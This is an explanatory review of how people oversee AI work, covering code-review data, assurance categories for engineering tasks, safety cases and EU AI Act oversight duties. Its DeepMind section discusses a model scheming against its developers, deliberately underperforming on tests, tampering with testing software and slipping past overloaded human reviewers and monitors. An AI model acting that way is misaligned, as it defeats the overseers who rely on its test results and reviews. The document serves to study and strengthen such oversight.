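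The rule never chose ethics and social impact, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it. A method that learns from variation in past judgements gives almost no weight to a concern that rarely comes up, however serious it is. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations name some aspects that a person must always judge. In their data, having a person always judge ethics added one question per paper and hardly affected prediction accuracy. The same precaution would suit any hazard that rarely appears in the training records.

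### One company's code reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose capacity for human review came under pressure. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

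| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the fall in the review rate suggests, because the total number of pull requests also grew substantially. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. If the baselines match, there were later 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of those had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

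Late in the period, the company began to let some pull requests through with only an AI review and automatic approval. He et al. do not describe a rule for choosing them. Changes written by AI were about as likely as other changes to get a human review, after adjusting for author, month and size. The researchers advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to set targets for the amount and depth of review alongside their targets for output.

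The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review also declined in public AI research projects, for both AI-written and other changes. But according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of projects that merged every agent-written change without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Projects that skipped reviews merged 69% of agent-written changes to tests without review but only 25% of bug fixes, which looks like a deliberate choice based on risk.

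As human review declined at the company, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while the number of all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

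He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't support any broader conclusion. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. The figures also leave out service failures and code that has become harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that the AI had introduced.

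## Dividing safety-engineering work between analysts and AI

The software company's reviewers judged changes to existing code, but safety engineers often have to judge a design before anyone has built it. They do this by working out how the design could fail and what evidence would show that it won't. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Puxue Tan (2026) divided one engineering study into 17 units of work and decided for each whether an AI could take part and what would justify relying on the result.

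The study examined a 2.4-metre section of an aluminium wing spar, the beam that carries the load along a wing. Tan, of Queen's University Belfast, wanted to know whether the metal would yield or the spar would buckle under a load at its tip. An AI wrote the program that draws the spar, ordinary engineering software calculated the stresses, and Tan judged whatever the software could not determine.

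### The assurance categories

| Type | What the AI does | What justifies using the result | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Produces the item | A fixed program checks it against a written specification | 1 |
| B | Produces the item | A statistical test, calibrated on earlier cases, accepts it | 0 |
| C (adjudicate) | Drafts the item | An authorised person accepts, revises or rejects it | 4 |
| C (assist) | Gives advice | An authorised person makes the decision | 6 |
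| D | Nothing | Established software does the work | 6 |
| E | Nothing | People usually do the work, and a record shows that no AI contributed | 0 |

A series of questions determines each unit's type. If established software already does the work and AI would add nothing useful, the unit is type D. If AI cannot contribute or the organisation does not allow it to, the unit is type E. If AI may advise but its output may not become the finished item, the unit is type C (assist). In the remaining units, AI may produce the item, and the type depends on how the item can be checked. The unit is type A if a reliable program can check it, type B if a calibrated statistical test can, and type C (adjudicate) if neither is available and a person must check it.

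The types offer different kinds of guarantee, so Tan does not rank them. Under type A, every accepted item meets the written specification, provided the checking program is correct. Type C guarantees only that a named person with the right authority made and recorded the decision, which may still be wrong.

Type B would guarantee a maximum error rate, but it needs a task that recurs many times. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted items are wrong, engineers need about 299 accepted examples with no errors, and one wing spar does not provide that many.

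### Three contrasting units

The only type A unit was the computer-aided design (CAD) program. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it in about 40 seconds, without access to the reference design or the checking program. The checker ran the program and measured the resulting shape, including the position of every hole, mostly to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The shape passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed, the AI would have had up to two more attempts. If all three had failed, an engineer's own program would have had to pass the same checks.

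Tan had tested the checker beforehand on 32 cases, including 15 deliberately altered versions of the reference design, such as one with a hole 1 mm out of place. The checker rejected all 15. This is good evidence that it catches errors of those kinds, but it does not show how often the checker would miss the errors an AI would make. The AI's single success is also weak evidence of its reliability, since a model that succeeds only 5% of the time would sometimes pass on its first attempt.

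Assessing the adequacy of the analysis was a type C (assist) unit, in which the AI compiled the evidence and proposed findings, and Tan made the judgement. The main calculation assumed that the spar bends only slightly, and a second calculation dropped that assumption. The two differed by at most 2%, within the 5% limit. But Tan had ruled in advance that agreement would not settle the question, because nobody had shown that the model of the load remained valid once the tip rotated. The tip moved by 1.3% of the spar's length, above the 1% level set for closer scrutiny. The unit's outcome was "adjudicate", meaning that the evidence was insufficient for a pass and a person had to decide what to conclude.

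The AI also helped draft the acceptance criteria, a type C (adjudicate) unit, and Tan approved them before any results existed. One criterion required the stress to stay below the level at which the metal yields. It also required the calculated stress to change by no more than 5% when the software divided the spar into smaller pieces, because a figure that keeps changing is not yet reliable. The drafters expected trouble near the clamped end, so the rule for the spar's flanges excluded the first 20 cm.

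They did not expect it at the other end, where the load enters. The highest remaining flange stress was there, and it rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 26% relative to the higher figure. That was only 53% of the yield limit, but the result could not pass under the criterion.

Both the AI that helped with the draft and the person who approved it missed the gap in the criteria that the run exposed. The 5% rule kept the gap from producing an unjustified pass, and Tan left the criteria unchanged after seeing the result. No unit has a recorded failure, however. The unit that produced the criteria has the outcome "not applicable" because its work was a decision made before the run.

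### What the study tested

Tan marked all 17 units "ready" before the run, meaning that the required evidence and authorisations were in place. Afterwards 12 had the outcome "pass", three "adjudicate" and two "not applicable". A pass means that the unit did its job. The unit that applied the acceptance criteria passed because it applied them correctly, although it could not confirm that the spar met any of the four stress criteria. (The spar did meet both buckling criteria.)

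| Part of the framework | Evidence from the study |
|---|---|
| Checking program | 32 test cases and one program written by an AI |
| Established software | All 21 calculations finished without reported errors |
| Further AI attempts and the engineer's fallback program | Never used |
| Types B and E | No units |
| Human judgement in the ten type C units | Recorded, but nobody measured how often it was right |

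More than half of the units therefore depended on the judgement of one person, who had also designed the framework. For these units, "ready" refers to paperwork and authority and is not based on an error rate.

A missing label can still be useful, because it may show an organisation that it does not have the type A check it believed it had. Tan also applied the framework to the records of an earlier version of the analysis, from April 2026, and none of its 22 items was ready. Checks that those records had presented as formal or statistical verification turned out to be human judgements that nobody had written down.

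Tan also derives a condition for when an AI with a checker does better than the engineers it replaces. If the checker applies the specification correctly, and rejected items go to a fallback as good as the engineers' usual work, then

gain = share accepted × (engineers' error rate on those items − share of accepted items that are still wrong)

Suppose the checker accepts 80% of the AI's designs, and engineers would have got 5% of those designs wrong. If 2% of the accepted designs meet the specification but are unsuitable for a reason it doesn't cover, the share of good designs rises by 0.8 × (5 − 2) = 2.4 percentage points. If 7% are unsuitable, the share falls by 1.6 points, even though the checker made no mistakes. The formula works only for recurring tasks, so Tan did not apply it to the spar.

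### The competence shadow

Tan's categories specify who decides, but not whether that person forms an opinion before or after seeing the AI's work. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that this order can determine whether AI helps or harms a safety analysis.

The main example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics literature might list collisions and mechanical failures but omit the ways a person with dementia could misunderstand the robot. An analyst who starts from that list may check the collisions carefully and never think about dementia. Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow and attributes it to four effects. The second column gives the share of the analyst's normal ability that Siddique assumes remains after each effect.

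| Effect on the analyst | Share of ability left |
|---|---|
| The list frames what counts as a hazard | 80% |
| Checking the list takes up most of the review | 30% |
| The analyst drops some findings because the AI did not list them | 70% |
| Managers shorten the analysis because the AI was fast | 60% |

Multiplying these gives *s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. If *A* is the share of hazards the AI finds and *H* the share the analyst finds when working alone, then for one reviewer

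share of hazards found = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *s* × *H*

With *A* = 0.65 and *H* = 0.85, this comes to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68. Out of 1,000 hazards, the AI lists 650 and the analyst adds only 30, while the same analyst would have found 850 without the AI.

Siddique derived this result from assumed values and did not measure any of them in safety work. The finding that nurses misjudged easy cases after seeing a wrong prediction makes the direction of the effect plausible, but it does not show how large the effect would be in hazard analysis.

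The conclusion holds even if the assumptions change considerably. Reviewing the AI's list is worse than working alone unless the analyst keeps at least 67% of their normal ability to find what the AI missed, and the assumed figure is 10%. The assumption that an analyst with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards looks too pessimistic, because people usually find the obvious ones first. If each hour of searching uncovered the same proportion of the remaining hazards, the total would be about 71% instead of 68%.

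A much better AI would also bring the review up to the level of the analyst working alone. Siddique states that the AI would have to find at least 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 84%, which is nearly the analyst's own rate.

### Four ways of working

Siddique compares four arrangements of the same analyst and the same AI.

| Way of working | Who sees what, and when | Share of hazards found, according to the model |
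|---|---|---|
| Analyst reviews AI output | The analyst reads the AI's list before searching | 68% |
| Both work independently | Neither sees the other's list until both have finished, and a lead analyst then merges them | 88% |
| AI only assists | The AI formats the analyst's work and looks up standards, but suggests no hazards | 84% |
| Analyst works first, AI then adds | The AI reads the analyst's finished list and suggests additions, which the analyst accepts or rejects | 90% |

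The 88% and 68% figures are not fairly comparable, because the 88% assumes three analysts and the 68% only one. With three reviewers, the first arrangement would reach 73% instead of 68%. With one analyst, the formula for independent work gives 84%, which is impossible because the analyst alone finds 85% and adding the AI's list cannot lower that total. The joint-miss formula gives a more sensible range, from 85% if the AI finds nothing new to about 95% if the errors are independent.

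The 90% is also sensitive to time pressure, which Siddique says affects the analyst's first search in the fourth arrangement but which the formula leaves out. If time pressure lowered the analyst's detection rate by 15%, which Siddique considers typical for independent work, the total would fall to 81%. A loss of about 8% would be enough to cancel the arrangement's advantage over using no AI. An organisation that shortens the first search because it expects the AI to catch the rest could easily end up worse off than with no AI.

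The table's middle column is more useful. When the analyst finishes a list before seeing the AI's, the AI cannot have influenced that list, whatever the true size of the shadow. PRAIM's safety net for radiologists worked the same way.

Some current tools follow the first arrangement. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI that generates a hazard analysis in sections and, after each one, asks the engineer what to add, remove or expand. It is also instructed to suggest areas where it may have missed hazards. These suggestions may lead engineers to look beyond the AI's list, but the AI still chooses where they look.

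### A decision table and a task analysis

A team with many tasks needs a way to choose among such arrangements. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a decision table with four inputs: how structured the task is, how easily someone can check the output, how much an error would cost, and how well the AI has done on this type of task before. The result is one of four tiers or a ban. In tier 1 a person does the work with some AI support. In tier 2 the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it. In tier 3 a person checks a sample, initially 20%, and in tier 4 the AI works within set limits and people audit it periodically. These are some of the table's rows:

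| Task and AI record | Low cost of error | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly structured, easy to check, AI mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Highly structured, easy to check, AI established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Moderately structured and checkable, AI established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Poorly structured or hard to check | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| AI unproven on this task | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

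An AI moves up a tier only after several work cycles with few errors and no critical ones (three cycles to leave tier 1, eight to reach tier 4), while any team member can move it down at once. In the bottom right corner of the table, an unproven AI can't do tasks where errors have serious consequences. But it can improve its record only by doing the task, so it has no way to qualify. A team could solve this by testing the AI on old projects, where its mistakes would do no harm.

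Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, begin with the people. Their method has three steps:

1. Observe and interview the people who do the task now, and record each subtask, the knowledge it takes and how they acquired that knowledge.
2. For each possible use of AI, describe the job that would be left for the person. Rate whether that person would still use the necessary knowledge regularly and still learn from experience, and change the division of work until the job is acceptable.
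3. Only then design the screens through which the person and the AI work together.

The order matters because a good screen does not help if nobody can do the job. Zinsli and colleagues consider supervising an AI impossible when it processes more data than a person could and uses a model the person does not understand. A designer following Fitts's list would assign the data to the machine for much the same reason, but the list does not cover what the person could then check.

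Suppose analysts have to identify the hazards when a care robot helps a resident with dementia out of bed. They need to summarise reports of past incidents, then list what could go wrong in this resident's home. The ratings behind this comparison are assumptions, but reasonable ones.

| Part of the task | Bara's table | The method of Zinsli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising incident reports | Structured, easy to check against the reports, AI established: the AI writes the summary and an analyst reviews it (tier 2) | Rejects this role, because analysts who no longer study the incidents lose the knowledge they need to check the summary and list hazards |
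| Listing hazards | Poorly structured, impossible to confirm as complete, costly if wrong: no AI | The analyst proposes hazards and the AI gives evidence for and against each |

The two methods lead to opposite allocations for each part. Under the table, AI is allowed where checking is easy, while under the task analysis it is allowed where the analyst keeps thinking. Zinsli and colleagues reached a similar result in their own example, a company that plans heating and ventilation systems. They found it problematic for an AI to derive requirements from old project data for a person to validate, but they accepted an AI that gives the pros and cons of a planner's ideas.

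Bara partly addresses this for the incident reports by requiring teams to periodically do any tier 2 task without AI to keep up their skills. Nobody has measured how often analysts would have to do this.

Banning AI from work on the list of hazards may not be the cautious choice. The main danger is overlooking a hazard, and an AI that can only add to a finished list cannot cause the analyst to overlook one. An AI that comments only on the analyst's ideas, the role that Zinsli and colleagues accept, will not supply a hazard the analyst missed. Siddique's fourth arrangement would suit this part of the work better than a ban or a commenting role, as long as the analyst still gets the full time for the first search.

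Another decision table comes close to that answer. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) classifies tasks by risk and complexity. Where both are high, it has people lead and the AI criticise their work. Bara's table would ban AI from many of the same tasks. A table makes a team's decisions consistent, but whoever filled in the cells has already made the important judgement.

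There is no evidence that either method leads to safer results. Bara illustrates the decision table with an imaginary six-person software team and says its thresholds are estimates that still need calibration. In that scenario, the team puts some documentation in tier 2, although the closest row of the table gives tier 1, and the AI's draft then needs heavy revision. The heating company is also fictional. The task-analysis method builds on *The supportive AI framework* (2025), which draws on theories of decision-making, learning and motivation. Afroogh and colleagues argue from other people's experiments, including the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and did not test their own table.

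Researchers could test this directly by giving teams the same old design, having each team divide the work between analysts and AI differently, and counting how many of the design's later recorded accidents each analysis anticipated. The count would cover only known hazards, since nobody has a complete list for any real product. The accident records would also have to be unpublished, because the AI might otherwise reproduce them from its training data.

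## Safety cases that rely on an AI or a human reviewer

Tan decided what evidence would justify relying on each unit of an engineering study. Before an organisation uses a system, someone has to combine such evidence into a judgement about the whole system. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the system depends on a human or AI reviewer, the safety case has to justify that dependence.

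### The parts of a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use a common scheme with three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, for example through test results, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. Safety engineers also look for defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn a claim or a step in the argument. A safety case for the reversing car with automatic brakes might contain these parts:

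| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car will not hit anyone while reversing out of a driveway at up to 5 km/h |
| Evidence | The car stopped in time in all 300 trials with dummies |
| Argument | The trials covered the light, weather and obstacles that drivers will meet |
| Defeater | Drivers can override the brakes with the accelerator, and nobody did so in the trials |

The claim can be false even if all 300 results are accurate. The engineers could remove the override, narrow the claim to exclude drivers who use it, or run trials in which drivers press the accelerator. If a doubt remains, they have to estimate the risk, and whoever is responsible for the car has to accept it.

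### Replacing one of two tender reviewers

Lee and colleagues apply the scheme to a pilot system for government tenders. Traditionally, two people independently score each supplier's bid on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss them or bring in a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaces one of the two reviewers and is given the bid, the relevant policies and the scoring rules. The developers chose not to train it on past decisions because it might then have agreed with human reviewers simply by repeating earlier scores.

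Nobody has a list of correct tender scores, so the developers could not measure an error rate. Lee and colleagues instead claim that the new process, which pairs a person with an AI, is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, which pairs two people. Both kinds of pair assessed the same 200 synthetic tenders under the same protocol. The human pairs were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases and the human-AI pairs in 2.8%, which was also below a preset limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the department can safely adopt the system.

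A simple check of the sample size uses the one-sided 95% upper bound

upper bound = *p* + 1.645 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases. For a rate of 2.8%, the bound falls below 5% once *n* reaches about 150. With 200 cases it is 4.7%, so the study passes this check.

The margin is thin, however, and the formula is too lenient when events are rare. An inconsistency rate of 2.8% in 200 cases corresponds to 5.6 cases, so it is presumably an average. An exact calculation gives an upper bound of 5.2% for five inconsistent cases and 5.8% for six, both above the limit. The study would have needed about 290 cases to meet the limit by this calculation. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, but that method is also unreliable with so few events.

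The comparison with human pairs is weaker still. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case in 200. If we treat the results as separate samples, they are compatible with the new pairs being inconsistent about 2.6 percentage points more often than the human pairs. The 5% limit does not help, because a new pair could meet it and still be inconsistent two thirds more often than the human pairs. The claim also covers fairness and safety, but the safety case gives no figures for either.

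### Why agreement does not show who is right

A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that inconsistency measures how often two reviewers differ and not how often they are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tenders contain a serious defect, such as a missing safety certificate. These two made-up pairs have the same inconsistency rate:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects that both reviewers find | 80 | 40 |
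| Defects that only one finds | 18 | 18 |
| Defects that both miss | 2 | 42 |
| Sound tenders on which they differ | 10 | 10 |
| Inconsistency rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Pair B misses 21 times as many defects as Pair A, but a defect that both reviewers miss counts as agreement. Reviewers also never discuss these defects, because they discuss only the cases on which they differ. A lower inconsistency rate can therefore be a bad sign. An AI that copied the human reviewer's scores would reduce the rate to zero and remove the disagreements that used to expose mistakes.

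In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) consider AI agents that pass selected items to a human expert. They prove that if all the agents judge items from the same underlying cues, no one can tell from their outputs whether a consensus is correct, however many agents take part. The expert's verdicts show how many of the selected items are good, but not how many good ones the agents left out.

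In one example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of them. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 papers could be acceptable, so the AI reviewers may have found as few as 13% of the acceptable papers or as many as all of them. Records of which AI reviewer selected each paper narrow the range, because little overlap suggests that all three missed many acceptable papers. This assumes that acceptable papers found by one reviewer are at least as likely as other acceptable papers to be found by the next. Estimating the number missed without assumptions about the reviewers requires experts to judge a random sample of the rejected papers. A sample of 192 would give an estimate within 50 of the true number, with 95% confidence.

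A government department could similarly ask experts to score a random sample of the tenders on which both reviewers agreed, but the experts' judgement, which would be the standard, could be wrong too. Some defects are unambiguous, and these are easy to plant in synthetic tenders. If a pair of reviewers found all of 59 planted defects, the department could be 95% confident that the pair misses fewer than 5% of defects of that kind. This would be better evidence than 200 comparisons of scores.

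The pilot system also gives its assessments and reasons to the remaining human reviewer, so automation bias could make the reviewer agree with it more often in daily use. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that, like PRAIM's safety net, shows reviewers the AI's assessment only after they have finished their own.

### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

The tender case relies on an AI to check people's work. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on people to check an AI's work, although its main subject is what the model cannot do. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals against its developers' intentions. The argument had two steps:

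1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests showed that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

The second step resembles a parallel check, because it holds if either set of tests is right. Suppose each set has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the causes are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1%. But a model that deliberately underperformed could distort both sets. If there is a 5% chance of this, making up half of each set's 10%, the chance that both mislead rises to about 5%.

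The first step, that a model would need exceptional stealth, holds only if human reviewers would catch anything less stealthy. DeepMind based this step on a comparison with employees, whose managers and colleagues have prevented all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company. The argument that the model is incapable of sabotage therefore depends partly on how well people detect it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who examined the case for about a day a week over three months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and releasing its tests, but found that the case fell short of what a deployment decision would require.

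### What the reviewers objected to

Their first objection was that DeepMind had not specified the oversight it relied on. Without a specification, nobody can estimate how often that oversight would fail. The case did not define who reviews the model's work, who may approve or block it, how quickly they can intervene, or how they would shut the model down. It also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

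The reviewers also questioned whether ordinary oversight prevents severe harm even when people do the work. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither case involved an attempt to evade oversight. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold for severe harm that Barrett and colleagues chose. The two cases show that DeepMind needed evidence for its premise that ordinary oversight prevents such harm, but because both were accidents at other companies, they do not show how often DeepMind's reviewers would miss deliberate sabotage.

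Even if oversight works for employees, it may not work for AI. Barrett and colleagues give four main reasons:

- **Speed.** An AI can finish an action before a person has understood it.
- **Scale.** Many copies can work at once, with access to more systems than one employee would have.
- **Correlated errors.** Copies of one model tend to share its faults.
- **Volume of output.** An AI can produce more work than people can read.

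Reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful changes when there are more changes than they can read carefully. Suppose they can carefully read 50 changes a day and recognise 90% of the harmful ones they read. If engineers produce 50 changes a day, the reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. If AI agents produce 500 and the reviewers read a random tenth, they catch 9%, even though they are just as skilled. At the software company that tripled its pull requests while its pool of reviewers grew by half, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

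Correlated errors can make failures less frequent but more widespread, even if the average number of errors stays the same. If 100 engineers each have an independent 1% chance of misinterpreting a safety rule, on average one of them does, and a colleague may notice. If 100 copies of a model have the same 1% chance but always err together, there is a 99% chance that none of them misinterprets the rule and a 1% chance that they all do. Copies that review each other's work would then all accept the same mistake.

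DeepMind had raised several of these doubts itself. It noted that a model might act too fast for people to keep up, have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, or write code that reviewers can't understand. It also said that companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee people, because of the volume of code or to save money. It had doubts about the tests too, partly because a model might deliberately underperform and the human results used for comparison were few and noisy.

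DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future, which it specified as four months for the model's immediate successors. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the risk left by these doubts nor explained why that risk was acceptable. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company.

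The reviewers judged the safety case as support for a deployment decision, but they acknowledge that DeepMind may have meant it as research. A research case with open doubts is useful because others can work on resolving them. The criticism matters more if DeepMind relied on the case to deploy the model. The reviewers could not establish whether it did, though DeepMind's published description of the model cites the case.

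### Testing the model and assuring the system

The broadest objection is that DeepMind relied on product assurance alone, and specifying the reviewer well would not have answered it. Product assurance is evidence about how the finished product behaves, such as a model's test results. System assurance also covers the software and people around the model, and the organisation that maintains them. Barrett and colleagues drew up a plausible version of the deployed system with eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model.

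The other components can change what the model can do. A model may fail a test of situational awareness because it does not know which computer it is running on, but in daily use, its instructions or stored notes may supply that information. Nine of the eleven awareness tests also required the same basic insight, that the model had to edit a configuration file to finish its task, so the tests were less varied than they looked. Barrett and colleagues judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model would not show this behaviour in similar tests, but weak evidence about the deployed system.

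Even a perfect score on every product test would not rule out several risks. The company may update the model after testing it. The testing software may be faulty, or the model may have interfered with it. Managers may weaken oversight under commercial pressure, and the staff responsible for safety may lack the necessary skills or be reluctant to report problems.

Testing alone would also take too long to show that a system meets the strictest safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. Aircraft makers have to keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours,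 or 115,000 years.

Aircraft makers instead combine tests with a detailed understanding of the design. If that understanding makes them 95% confident that there are no dangerous faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction covering a period about ten times as long as the test. Engineers cannot examine a neural network in the same way, so they have much less to add to its test results. A model used inside a company may not have to meet the standard for airliners, but the same difficulty arises with less demanding targets.

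Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. For example, a fixed limit on a robot's force works whatever the AI decides. A human reviewer can also act as a guard, but a person is not a simple component with a fixed response. A safety case that relies on a reviewer therefore needs evidence that the person is reliable, rather than evidence that the AI is. Bloomfield also took part in the review of DeepMind's case, which used a method he developed with Rushby, so the two works are not independent.

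### What a case must show about a human reviewer

DeepMind's reviewers asked developers to describe their oversight in enough detail for outsiders to judge it, and to provide evidence that it operates in practice. Their objections, together with the earlier studies of nurses, radiologists and testers, suggest that a safety case should establish five things.

| Quality | What the case should show | A doubt that could defeat it |
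|---|---|---|
| Workload | How many cases each reviewer handles and how long each one takes, at the busiest expected times | The AI's output grows faster than the review team |
| Competence | Reviewers can recognise the relevant hazards without the AI's help | The AI's work is too complex for them to follow |
| Information | What reviewers see, and whether they see the AI's opinion before forming their own | The only account of an action comes from the AI that took it |
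| Authority | Who may block an action or shut the system down, and how quickly | The harm occurs before the decision takes effect |
| Measured detection | What share of hazards reviewers stop during normal work | The test used unusually obvious hazards or a light workload |

EU law also requires people who oversee high-risk AI to be competent, but a qualification is only indirect evidence that someone will notice a hazard. Authority to intervene, likewise, only helps if it is used in time. A supervisor who checked Knight Capital's orders once an hour could have recognised every faulty one and still have been too late. Barrett and colleagues recommend having different people set the AI's task, review its work and hold the power to take it offline, because a safety case that mentions only "human oversight" may leave one of these roles unfilled.

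The first four qualities give reasons to expect good detection, and the fifth tests that expectation. Suppose a company claims that at most 5% of harmful changes will get past an AI monitor and a human reviewer. The monitor misses 20%, so the reviewer has to catch at least 75% of what it misses. To test this, the company takes harmful changes that the monitor has missed and plants them among the reviewer's ordinary work. If the reviewer catches all of the first 11, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer's true catch rate is above 75%. If the reviewer misses one, the company needs 18 planted changes in total for the same confidence.

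This small test measures the arrangement at the mission level, much as the Arizona team wanted to know how often a path declared clear was clear. Its result applies only to the reviewer tested, the kinds of change planted and the workload at the time. A company cannot assume that a reviewer will reach 75%, because the testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed.

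The safety case should also state when this evidence expires. DeepMind's four-month period was not tied to any measurable condition. A company could instead agree to repeat the test whenever it updates the model, gives the AI new tools, or increases the number of changes per reviewer by more than a fifth. If the AI's output doubled in the second month, the company would have to test its reviewers again or slow the AI down, even though the safety case was only a few weeks old.

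## Human oversight required by the EU AI Act

The law can require a human reviewer even if a safety case shows that a system works better without one. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does so for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in video with a database). Others are high-risk because they are products that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. Software that reads mammograms will normally fall under Annex I as a medical device. A general coding agent such as Claude Code normally falls under neither annex.

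### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
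- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

Designers have to work out which state is safe. Halting a robot arm usually removes a hazard, but halting software that doses chlorine into drinking water may create one unless the dosing continues at a fixed rate.

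Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and nobody has to approve every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. That restriction suggests that a person must take part in each decision. Article 14 allows an overseer to watch many decisions and intervene in a few, so it permits management by exception as well as management by consent.

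Article 14's provision on automation bias is weak because it concerns overseers' awareness of the bias, not their success in resisting it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not of all diagnoses, so the AI may still have helped overall. Article 14 also sets no detection rate for overseers to reach. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* explains that a threshold would be hard to set because nobody has an objective standard of "safe enough" and an overseer's effectiveness depends on the technology, the person and the circumstances.

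### Who has to do what

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to ensure that the system complies with Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties.

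| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Builds oversight tools into the system where technically feasible | Uses the system according to its instructions |
| Procedures | Identifies measures that the deployer should carry out | Carries them out, but may organise its own staff and resources |
| People | Designs for the people who will oversee the system | Assigns people with competence, training, authority and support |
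| Operation | Receives reports of risks and serious incidents | Monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months and suspends use if it may present a risk |

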